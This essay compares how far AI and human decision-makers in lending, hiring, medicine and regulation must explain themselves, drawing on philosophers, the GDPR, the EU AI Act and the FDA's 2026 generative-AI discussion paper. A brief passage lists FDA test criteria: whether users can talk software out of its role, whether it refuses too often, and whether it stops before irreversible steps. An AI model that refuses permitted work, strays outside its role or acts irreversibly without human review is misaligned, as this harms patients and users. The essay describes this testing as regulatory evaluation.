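A loan officer who turns down an applicant because his income is too irregular may sincerely believe that this was her reason, even if his unshaven face influenced her more. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher who thinks that well-groomed applicants have a better chance with human credit checkers than dishevelled ones. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Yet some proposals for regulating AI would require software to reveal its internal processes, which no institution asks of a loan officer or a judge. Zerilli and his colleagues suspect that this higher standard comes from overestimating how transparent humans are.

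They propose that software should give the kind of explanation people give, which they describe using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. Taking this stance means explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims, without describing the underlying mechanism. The nearest equivalent for software is a statement of which facts counted and how much. A program that estimates a driver's chance of an accident could report how much her age, experience and number of night trips affected the estimate, and which of these would have to change for the result to be different.

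Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and dispute only the form it should take. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that fairness and the ability to contest decisions depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. Under either position, a lender must still give reasons even if its software is accurate. Human loan officers give reasons, so a system that gave none would do worse.

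Requiring AI to match humans in every respect is not a double standard, because it asks AI only to equal humans. But the double-standard argument does affect what counts as equal. To match a loan officer at explaining decisions, software needs only to give reasons as useful as hers, and hers may leave out what really influenced her.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, the economist Jason Collins writes as if algorithms had always made the decisions in courts, banks and admissions offices, and someone now wanted to introduce humans. He grants that humans notice anomalies that rigid algorithms miss, and that institutions can hold people directly accountable. But humans do badly when he applies the principles that people usually apply to AI. Judges and loan officers commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a run of similar outcomes to end. Pathologists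 who rated the same biopsies twice agreed only moderately with themselves, with a correlation of 0.63, where identical ratings would give 1. Keeping up the pretence, Collins concludes that society risks substantial harm if it deploys humans before they meet some basic principles.

Collins's satire works against anyone who favours human judgement merely because it came first. It supports neural networks less, because the algorithms he praises for transparency are mostly simple ones, and he concedes that deep networks are hard to interpret. By his comparison, a short scoring rule is more transparent than either a human or a deep network.

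### Familiar and unfamiliar failures

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts that human deciders are opaque but denies that this settles whether AI should be more transparent. He restates the argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as humans, and if so, people are mistaken to want AI to be more transparent. His version claims more than the original, since Zerilli and his co-authors also want more transparency, provided it is of a useful kind. But it isolates the step that someone who defends judging AI by its results needs, from "no less transparent" to "no need for more transparency".

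Hill rejects that step because the hidden processes may not be equally dangerous. Human minds developed slowly and in similar environments, and people have long experience of how human judgement goes wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. He takes his extreme example from Bostrom, who worries that an AI might carry out an instruction by turning the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would choose that, however little she understood her own reasons. A more ordinary example is discrimination. Human racism is fairly predictable, so auditors know some of the signs, but Hill fears that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

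This shows that people may need more assurance about AI than about humans, even when the two are equally opaque, but not that the assurance has to come from transparency. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with a program needs assurance about only that program. It can keep the program unchanged and run it on 100,000 old scans before any patient depends on it, which it couldn't do with a newly qualified radiologist. But such a test finds only the kinds of failure that the old scans bring out, and Hill is concerned about failures that nobody has thought of. Reading the model would help with those if a reader could recognise the fault, as the researchers did with asthma.

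In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) describe two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher standard. One is when the design is faulty. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle and an automatic system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted accordingly. That account leaves out the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

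Human errors have underlying causes too, and Günther and Kasirzadeh mention a neurological disorder that makes people swear involuntarily. But neuroscientists can't usually trace a decision to the wiring of a brain, and nobody can easily rewire one. Engineers can often examine an algorithm's design and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person decides. They treat the higher standard for algorithms as a default that other considerations could override, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque system that might lead to a breakthrough.

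The Boeing case is a good argument for giving investigators access to the design. It is less relevant to what a patient should be told about her diagnosis. A hospital that puts outcomes first could fully accept this demand for access, since finding and fixing faults improves results.

The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes, systems whose calculations no one can translate into anything resembling a belief or a reason. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from the colours of 1,200 pixels. One feature it relies on might be the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by two further terms. The network may be very accurate, but this feature doesn't correspond to "has four legs" or to any other thought. Changing one pixel to blue might reverse the result for one picture but not the next, so knowing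 about that pixel doesn't help anyone predict the network's output. A second program could put the feature into words, but nobody could check whether the description was accurate.

If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right, the explanations that Zerilli and his co-authors propose aren't available for some of the systems that most need them. Günther and Kasirzadeh take this as a reason to hold such systems to a higher standard and to explain them at the level of their design. But the systems would already fail the ordinary standard, because a person can at least give a reason for her judgement, such as that she saw four legs and a tail.

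### When a less accurate system gives better health

The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard challenge London's fifth premise, which treats a loss of accuracy as a loss to patients. A diagnosis improves someone's health only if people act on it properly. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted software to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. For the second group, knowing why the software had marked an area was more useful than a few extra points of accuracy. Experts are also prone to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing that it performs well. This aversion is most common when they have seen the algorithm make a mistake, even a minor one, or when they find it opaque.

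Some invented figures show how this could reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 80% of patients correctly. An opaque system is right for 95%, but doctors follow it half the time and otherwise rely on their own judgement. An interpretable system is right for 90%, and doctors follow it nine times out of ten.

| | Opaque system | Interpretable system |
|---|---|---|
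| Correct when used alone | 95% | 90% |
| Share of cases in which doctors follow it | 50% | 90% |
| Correct diagnoses overall | 87.5% | 89% |

With these numbers, the less accurate system gives 15 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. This assumes that doctors are no more likely to overrule the opaque system when it is wrong than when it is right. If they were good at catching its errors, the opaque system could lead to more correct diagnoses than the less accurate one.

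London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because it harms some patients' health. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a blanket preference for accuracy can be a lethal prejudice too. They want hospitals to stop assuming that the more accurate system will do patients more good, but they don't want hospitals to reject opaque systems.

Their argument is about AI that advises doctors, though, and it can favour the opaque system when AI replaces them. In the table, the opaque system used alone would diagnose 95% of patients correctly, more than either combination with doctors. If accuracy is lost because doctors distrust the system, a hospital that puts outcomes first has a reason to take them out of the decision. Collins similarly claims that people working with an algorithm typically do worse than the algorithm would alone. The objection still applies in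 part without doctors, because patients who don't believe an unexplained result may refuse the operation or not come back for treatment.

It is also uncertain how much explanations would reduce distrust. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of the field, reports that they may increase clinicians' trust in an AI system, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on how developers present them and how clinicians interpret them. A designer who gives up some accuracy to make a system easier to understand therefore has to check that doctors use it better as a result.

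### From test accuracy to results in use

Hinton could stipulate that his AI surgeon cured 90% of patients, but a hospital has to find out the actual cure rate. The same problem arises in the wider debate about double standards. The Psychologist reports one research team's argument that society may lose out if it demands more transparency from inscrutable but more accurate algorithms than from people. The magazine's writer replies that someone first has to provide clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

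Developers usually test a diagnostic system's accuracy on cases with known answers. Often doctors supplied those answers, so the score measures agreement with those doctors. This method can't show that a system is better than they are, because it counts every disagreement as the system's mistake. A system can also score well by relying on details that aren't signs of disease. Grote cites a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many were highly accurate in tests, but relied on text markers on the image, the position of the patient's shoulders or similar cues. A hospital that marks its images differently couldn't count on the same accuracy.

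Grote thinks differences between hospitals weaken London's comparison of AI with drugs. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect similar effects elsewhere, although philosophers of science dispute how far this holds. But an AI system that works at one hospital can fail at another in the same city because the cameras or the patients are different. One system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, the system couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

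London asks for much more than a high test score. He wants regulators to approve an AI system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, and to discourage other uses. He also wants developers to test it on data from varied settings and find where it stops being accurate. Before hospitals rely on it, researchers should compare it with standard care in trials that follow new patients and measure outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as conditions change.

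For the eye-screening system, such a trial could have some clinics use the software while others send their images to specialists. Researchers would count how many patients in each group lost their sight over the following years. They would have to include patients whose images the software couldn't grade, who never appear in a test on carefully selected images. The count would also include patients who lost their sight because they were never treated, even though the software had found their disease. An accuracy test would record those cases as correct diagnoses. The trial would have to use the software in the role the hospital plans for it. If ophthalmologists review every result during the trial, they may correct some of the software's errors and overrule some of its correct findings, so the trial wouldn't show how patients fare when the software decides alone.

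## The case that people are owed an explanation whatever the accuracy

A trial might show that patients live longer when software diagnoses them than when doctors do. People who think patients are owed an explanation can accept that result and still object if nobody can tell a patient why the software reached its conclusion about her.

Like Baecker's expectations of physicians, the duty to give reasons sets a minimum for any decision-maker, so it can be stricter or looser than the rule that AI must match humans in every respect. A bank whose loan officers never explain a refusal wrongs its applicants, even though software that also gave no reasons would satisfy the rule. Software that explains refusals adequately fulfils the duty, but it fails the rule if the officers explained them better.

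Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, ties the need for an explanation to the decision and the harm it can do, regardless of who or what decides. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts with a case that involves no software. She retells Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and eventually execute a man who never learns the charge. Defenders of the duty to explain don't hold AI to a double standard, because the duty binds human officials too.

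### Planning around unknown rules

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, bases the duty on people's control over their own lives.

1. People shape their lives partly by preparing for important decisions, for instance by taking a degree that employers want.
2. To prepare, they need to know which facts about them affect the decision, and in what direction.
3. An opaque procedure hides this from them.
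4. It therefore weakens their control over their lives, even if its decisions are accurate and fair.

He imagines a program called GOV-1 that fills all government jobs from a questionnaire. No team of people or rival program would choose better candidates. Rejected applicants can have a different system reconsider them, and the government answers for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government job can't tell whether to spend next year on extra mathematics, the student union or an exchange programme, or how much of the rest of her life to give up for any of them.

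Vaassen argues that the student needs to know which changes in her answers would reliably change the result. Researchers could find that out without understanding how GOV-1 works internally, by varying the answers and recording what happens. They would have to leave out patterns too narrow to be useful, such as a tiny advantage that only one small group of applicants gets from its Twitter handles. They might also mistake a correlation for a cause. Vaassen thinks only case-by-case testing can show whether such methods are reliable enough.

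He also admits that publishing the criteria has drawbacks. If students learn that GOV-1 favours members of debate clubs, some will join only to get the job, and membership will be a weaker sign of skill. Wealthy applicants may also find it easier to acquire whatever the program rewards. He concludes that transparency is worth demanding, but not regardless of these drawbacks.

The argument is weaker for diagnosis. A patient can't prepare for a scan the way a student prepares for a job application, and knowing which pixels mattered won't help her plan the next five years. She needs her prognosis and her treatment options, which an opaque system could supply. Reasons matter more once someone recommends a treatment, because she has to decide whether to accept it. If a recommendation against surgery depends mainly on her age, and she is unusually fit, she has grounds to ask a surgeon to look again.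 Buijsman cites the philosopher Chan, who thinks respect for a patient's dignity and autonomy requires being able to explain both diagnoses and treatment recommendations.

### Due consideration

Some legal theorists think procedures can treat people unjustly even when they reach the right result. Buijsman quotes Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that a defendant should have the chance to speak and present evidence even if the court would decide correctly without it. This view rests on a duty of *due consideration*, which requires someone with power over another person to pay attention to her particular case.

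Reasons matter because claimants usually can't observe whether anyone paid attention to what they said. Suppose a claimant writes to tell a benefits office that her income was high in spring only because she worked extra night shifts. Unlike a bare refusal, a reply that mentions the night shifts and explains why the rules still count that income gives her some evidence that an official took in what she wrote.

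This argument supports AI explanations less than it first seems to. If due consideration means taking account of every relevant fact, software may do it better than an official handling forty files. A language model could also mention the night shifts in a polite letter even if they had no effect on the decision. If due consideration instead means that someone cares how the decision affects the person, an explanation of the software's output won't provide it. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that giving a decision-maker's reasons presupposes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Neither opaque models nor the methods for explaining them meet that condition, so presenting their outputs as reasons may lead users to rely on them too much.

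The duty would then fall on people at other points in the process. Officials can think about seasonal workers when they choose the criteria, and somebody can read her objection afterwards. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose view Buijsman also summarises, says something similar about power in general. He argues that those who govern others through AI have to exercise that power legitimately, which takes more than good results. On his account, explanations help because they give people a way to challenge that power.

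### Self-advocacy and a refused loan

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, her term for people's ability to have a say in an institution's rules, adapt their behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. She thinks a demand counts as a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. She applies the right to institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, including private ones that distribute important goods such as credit.

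Suppose a lender's software rejects a nurse's application for a €15,000 loan. Her options then depend on what the lender tells her.

| Reason given | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|
| Her file shows an unpaid phone bill | Prove that the bill belongs to someone with the same name, and ask for a new decision |
| Repayments on her existing debts take 45% of her income, and the limit is 40% | Pay off her car loan and apply again |
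| She has had three employers in two years | Argue that agency nurses often change employers without losing income, and that the rule is unfair to them |

If the letter says only that she doesn't qualify, she can still ask for her file and look for errors, but she won't know which entries mattered. She might spend a year paying off the car and then be turned down again because of the same phone bill. She can't object to the rule about employers because she doesn't know it exists.

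Greater accuracy would help with only part of this. A more accurate lender might make fewer mistakes about phone bills, but even if the refusal were correct, the nurse would still need to know how to qualify. A rule about employers could also predict defaults well and still treat agency nurses unfairly.

For the phone bill and the debt limit, she needs a causal explanation of what led to the refusal. For the rule about employers, she also needs a justification for counting a change of job against anyone. Vredenburgh similarly argues that people mostly need causal information to adapt to rules, and need the reasons behind the rules to criticise them.

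She thinks a general account of the rules is often enough for people to find mistakes. An Australian government algorithm looked for welfare fraud by assuming that people earned their income evenly across the year. It sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work, whose income was high in some fortnights and close to zero in others. Once campaigners made the method public, people could correct mistaken notices without knowing exactly how the algorithm had processed their own file.

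Evidence of unfairness may not be enough if the institution leaves out its reasons. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and few would know what a red score was supposed to measure or whether it was relevant to the job. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free experts who can interpret a decision and help people challenge it. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing.

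Vredenburgh answers the problem of cost by saying that institutions need to describe only the main rules, which for a complicated model may mean building a simpler one that approximates it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that explanations that would satisfy people's reasons for wanting them are difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and she recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. But a lender that can't explain its model could use a simpler one, so the difficulty might be a reason to reject the model rather than the duty to explain. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would likewise rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. She allows vaguer explanations when an institution hands out benefits people compete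 for, such as jobs.

### Explanation as a way to better results

Buijsman accepts these procedural arguments and adds that people who care only about outcomes should usually want explanations too. Like Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, he points out that people may use an accurate system's output badly. In one experiment he reports, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and they did no better than people without help. In another, professional recruiters made worse choices with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort when using the more accurate system.

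The evidence that explanations solve this problem is mixed. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people which facts influenced an output, or what would have changed it, has barely improved their performance. He suspects that these methods fail to explain anything, since participants also got no better at predicting what the system would do. A few studies did find improvement when the explanations were designed for the task. In an experiment with reasoning puzzles, people who saw only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people who also saw its explanations, and still did after it became less accurate. These findings modestly support a general claim about explanations, and none of the experiments tested software that decides alone.

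His other outcome-based argument also applies to replacement. Institutions improve by correcting their mistakes, and people can challenge faulty reasoning only if they know what it was. Publishing a system's purpose, error rates and biases helps people oppose the system as a whole, but it doesn't show the nurse what went wrong with her application. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system gives better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate process whose decisions can be explained, which would leave only the procedural arguments.

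He concludes that institutions should avoid uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making, especially those where the output is nearly the same thing as the decision. This leaves room for opaque systems in other roles, and he gives three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis proposes possible diagnoses and suggests which tests would narrow them down. The doctor can explain her diagnosis by the test results without mentioning the software.
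- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient had further tests.
- A health insurer's software pays claims that score highly enough. Employees judge all the others without its help, so there is always a person who can explain a refusal.

The insurer has replaced human judgement for the claims it pays automatically. Buijsman accepts this because nobody needs to contest a payment. But the same division of work would be risky in diagnosis. The insurer loses money if its software wrongly approves a claim, whereas a patient whom diagnostic software wrongly classifies as healthy bears the harm herself and may not find out in time to object. The Swedish arrangement partly protects her because a radiologist also looks at every image.

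### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. It can't just say her score was too low. The duty is the same whether a person or a program decided. The required explanation is causal but thin. The lender must name factors it actually considered, but under the regulation's official commentary, it needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The nurse would learn that her employment history mattered, but the lender wouldn't have to defend the rule it applied.

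Vredenburgh contrasts this with American discrimination law, under which an employer has to justify a hiring practice if statistics suggest that it disadvantages a protected group. A rejected applicant has no general right to know why she didn't get the job.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more than credit decisions. Article 22 concerns decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In 2022, Vaassen followed legal scholars who doubted that this included an explanation of an individual decision.

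The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of that doubt in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much she may see.

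The words "actually applied" point to a causal explanation. A company that accurately described a foolish criterion would satisfy this duty, although the customer could then use the description to challenge the decision. The GDPR duty also covers only solely automated decisions, which excludes those in which a person plays a real part. Vaassen worried that even minimal human involvement would release a company from the duty. The court narrowed this exception in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

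Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies to certain systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and hiring. If a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role means giving a causal explanation. The "main elements" might include a justification, but the article doesn't explicitly require one. Most diagnostic software isn't on this list, because the Act treats it as high-risk under the rules for medical devices. The article therefore gives little help to a patient who wants to know why a program read her scan as it did.

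The Article 86 right to an explanation was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) that an amending law, the Omnibus, had delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so the delay may not formally cover it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and people may struggle to use it before the rules that define those systems apply.

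### Emergencies and unwanted reasons

Suppose software in an emergency department finds that an unconscious man has had a stroke and needs a drug within minutes. It would be absurd to require an explanation before treating him. Doctors already treat unconscious patients without asking for consent, and the hospital can give its reasons the next day. By then it is too late to refuse the drug, but he or his family can still find out whether someone made a mistake. An emergency therefore justifies only a delay in explaining, and only if the hospital keeps a record of what the software used and someone can explain the output afterwards.

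Other patients have plenty of time and don't want reasons. Vredenburgh treats the right as a claim, so a person can require an explanation from the institution but doesn't have to listen to one. Vredenburgh also recognises that people have other things to do than study the institutions that affect them. A patient can reasonably waive her claim by telling her doctor to skip the details. But she can't waive it for everyone else, and a hospital usually chooses one system for all its patients. If it picks an opaque system because most patients never ask for reasons, it will have no answer for those who do, including those who ask only after treatment has failed.

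### When explanation costs lives

The view is hardest to defend when even the best explainable system leads to more deaths. Suppose diagnostic errors kill 20 of every 1,000 patients when a hospital uses an opaque system, and 30 when it uses the best explainable one. Before anyone falls ill, choosing the explainable system raises each patient's risk of death by one percentage point. Vredenburgh requires that the burden a right imposes be justifiable to every person affected. It is hard to see how the hospital could justify that extra risk, particularly to patients who wouldn't have asked for an explanation.

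Vaassen also allows other goods to outweigh transparency, and Buijsman would look for another way to use the opaque system before giving it up. So although all three think accuracy doesn't cancel the duty to explain, none of them shows that a hospital must fulfil it even when doing so would lose ten lives per thousand. Anyone who defends the duty without exceptions needs a further argument for why being given a reason matters that much to a patient.

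The hospital would first have to check that it must choose between accuracy and explanation. If the opaque system flags a possible cancer, a biopsy may confirm it, and the surgeon can give the result as her reason for operating. The conflict is more serious where no independent test exists, for example when software predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight. Even then, the hospital can tell patients what the system predicts, how often it is wrong for people like them, and whom to speak to if they disagree.

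Denying treatment differs from diagnosing a disease because the patient who wants reasons may be the one who goes without care. Suppose the patient who ranks low for a transplant because of an error in her record was ranked by opaque software that saves more lives than the doctors' own ranking would. She could accept that and still ask which facts lowered her rank. If the hospital can test how removing each entry from her record changes her rank, she may be able to find the error while the hospital keeps using the software.

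## The case for requirements graded by task and risk

A mistake by software that ranks patients for transplants can kill someone, while a mistake by software that suggests a cream for a rash usually means a few more days of itching. People who favour graded requirements think the transplant software should have to pass much stricter tests before it replaces anyone. They also think a system should be tested only on the job it will do, so a program that reads chest X-rays doesn't need to be able to set a broken wrist. A rule that AI must match humans in every respect could also ignore irrelevant skills, but it would require both the transplant software and the rash software to match humans on every relevant one.

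Supporters of this view often compare AI with doctors at the start of their careers. A doctor takes exams that sample her knowledge, works under supervision, and gets her licence without being tested on every illness she will meet. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard's school of public health want regulators to oversee clinical *generative AI* in a similar way, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Generative AI produces new text or images and includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program that looks for one kind of tumour takes in a scan and returns a score, so developers can test it on a representative set. But patients can type anything into a chatbot, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. Patel and Blumenthal conclude that nobody could feasibly check every possible exchange before approval.

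### The FDA's two axes

The FDA develops this idea in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it released on 18 August 2026 to collect comments on 26 questions. The paper isn't draft or final guidance and sets no requirements for manufacturers.

The FDA's risk framework has two axes. The first is a four-step scale that runs from software that only informs to software that acts alone. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives examples. Software that estimates someone's risk of a future heart problem only informs her, while software that strongly urges her to seek emergency care directs an action. Assigning a diagnosis or prescribing a drug counts as taking an action. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

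The FDA examples below show why it uses both axes. They come from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a company that helps manufacturers bring AI devices to market.

| What the software does | Informs or acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Informs | Lower |
| Tells a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care | Informs | Higher |
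| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts | Lower |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts | Higher |

A manufacturer can't make a firm recommendation less directive by adding "talk to your doctor". Software for patients may count as riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Software that measures something or processes a signal may also rank higher on the harm axis, since its users often can't check the result. The FDA would judge a chatbot by where realistic conversations lead, because a patient may start by asking what a drug does and end up being told to stop taking it. Software that tells patients when to seek emergency care can cause harm by missing emergencies, but also by sending everyone to hospital.

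### Two devices compared

The strep program and the stroke program both act alone, so they sit at the same point on the first axis. The strep program prescribes only after a test has confirmed the infection. A mistake usually means an unsuitable antibiotic and occasionally a serious allergic reaction. A pharmacist may notice the mistake first, and the patient has time to ring a doctor. The stroke program orders a drug that dissolves blood clots. If bleeding rather than a clot caused the stroke, the drug can kill the patient, and nobody can take back the dose an hour later. The stroke program is therefore higher on the second axis and should require more evidence.

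As Covington notes, the FDA hasn't said what evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to its three existing risk classes for medical devices.

The grid also leaves some pairs of programs unranked. The stroke program is riskier than the strep program because it is equal on one axis and higher on the other. The chest-pain software is less independent than the strep program but can do more harm, so regulators have to decide how much weight to give independence relative to severity before they can say which of the two needs stronger evidence.

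### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering two stages of testing before approval. In the first, *benchmarking*, the software takes standard tests that involve no patients. Manufacturers would test the finished product, with its instructions, safeguards and interface, because a general-purpose model's own exam results reveal little about a device that uses it. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a manufacturer would use those that suit its device:

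- **Safety.** Testers would measure how soon the software recognises an emergency as a patient's story unfolds, and whether a user can talk it into tasks outside its role. Refusing too often would count as a failure, and so would sounding certain about a contested question.
- **Clinical proficiency.** The software would have to know current guidelines, ask follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis, and calculate doses correctly. It would also have to communicate with empathy, without coercion, and in words that people with little medical knowledge understand.
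- **Generalisability.** It should cope with rephrased questions and long conversations, and work equally well for people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy.
- **Independent action.** Software that carries out several steps by itself would have to notice when one of its tools fails, and stop for a human before doing anything irreversible.

This list includes empathy and fairness between groups, so it covers much of what a defender of the every-respect rule would ask for. But none of the ten elements tests whether a patient can find out why the software reached a decision about her or get that decision changed. A device could pass all ten without giving the reasons that European law, for example, requires for some automated decisions.

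The second stage is *clinical confirmation*, evidence that the device works in real or realistic use. The FDA describes five approaches. Developers can run the software on past patients' data, or run it in a clinic while staff treat patients without seeing its outputs. They can have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge how the software handled real cases. The most demanding approach is a study that follows new patients, sometimes with random assignment. The FDA wouldn't require such a study for every device.

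A silent run suits software that will decide alone, because it records what the software would have done without a doctor correcting it. But nobody acts on the outputs, so it can't show how patients would have fared. Doctors could probably infer that from the prescriptions in the case of the strep program, but for the stroke program it is much harder to avoid the trials London demands, which measure patients' outcomes.

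Both stages need a comparator. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA raises the possibility of using a panel of clinicians or a median clinician, or of measuring the clinician and the device as a team. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA also asks whether evaluators should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a late appointment with a specialist or no care.

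That last comparator could allow approval of a device that is worse than most doctors. This may be right for a district with no doctor. But if the approval also covered cities, a hospital there could replace good doctors with the device and leave its patients worse off. Approval granted on this basis should therefore be limited to places without doctors.

### Responses and legal doubts

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the commenters included patients, providers and device companies.

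The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but says the FDA hasn't given manufacturers a consistent way to place a device on them, and it asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns that if a small change in how a company describes its software greatly increases the regulatory burden, companies will design their products to fit the boundary rather than to address the risk. That should worry patients too, although the Chamber's members include device manufacturers, who have an obvious interest in predictable and modest requirements. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually. It also opposes treating software as riskier merely because patients use it, since a tool that prepares a patient for her next appointment is very different from one that tells her to change her dose today.

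The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, published a framework in August 2026 that keeps physicians central. If that means a physician must be involved in every decision, software could never be allowed to act alone, the last step on the FDA's activity axis, however strong the evidence.

The FDA says its paper doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it describes. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would "almost certainly require statutory changes". One likely difficulty is that most AI devices reach the market under a different test from comparison with a median clinician. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Chamber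 warns against letting the grid become an unofficial classification system, because existing law already determines how the FDA classifies devices.

Before the paper came out, industry and doctors disagreed about whether new rules were needed. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to approval.

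Formal rules may be far off. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. But Covington points out that after its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general, the FDA took two years to produce an action plan and longer to produce the main guidance documents.

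### Limited permissions already in use

On 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that talks to patients and helps with dosing insulin, a risky treatment. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. The language model can talk with the patient, but it can't invent a new way of setting the dose.

Advice about insulin ranks high for potential harm because a large overdose can kill. UpDoc's conditions reduce the risk by limiting what the language model can affect. That is a sensible way to introduce such software, but regulators can learn little from the clearance about whether a language model could set the dose itself. Clearance through the equivalence route also does not establish that patients do as well as they would with a doctor.

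The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and says none appears to be generative. This is hard to reconcile with Innolitics' account of UpDoc, unless officials regard the fixed protocol as the device and the language model as its interface.

Two newer products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, are closer to diagnosis. Both draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. In 2026 the FDA gave them a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product. If a hospital sent out the drafts without a radiologist checking them, the software would be acting independently, and under the FDA's approach it would need stronger evidence.

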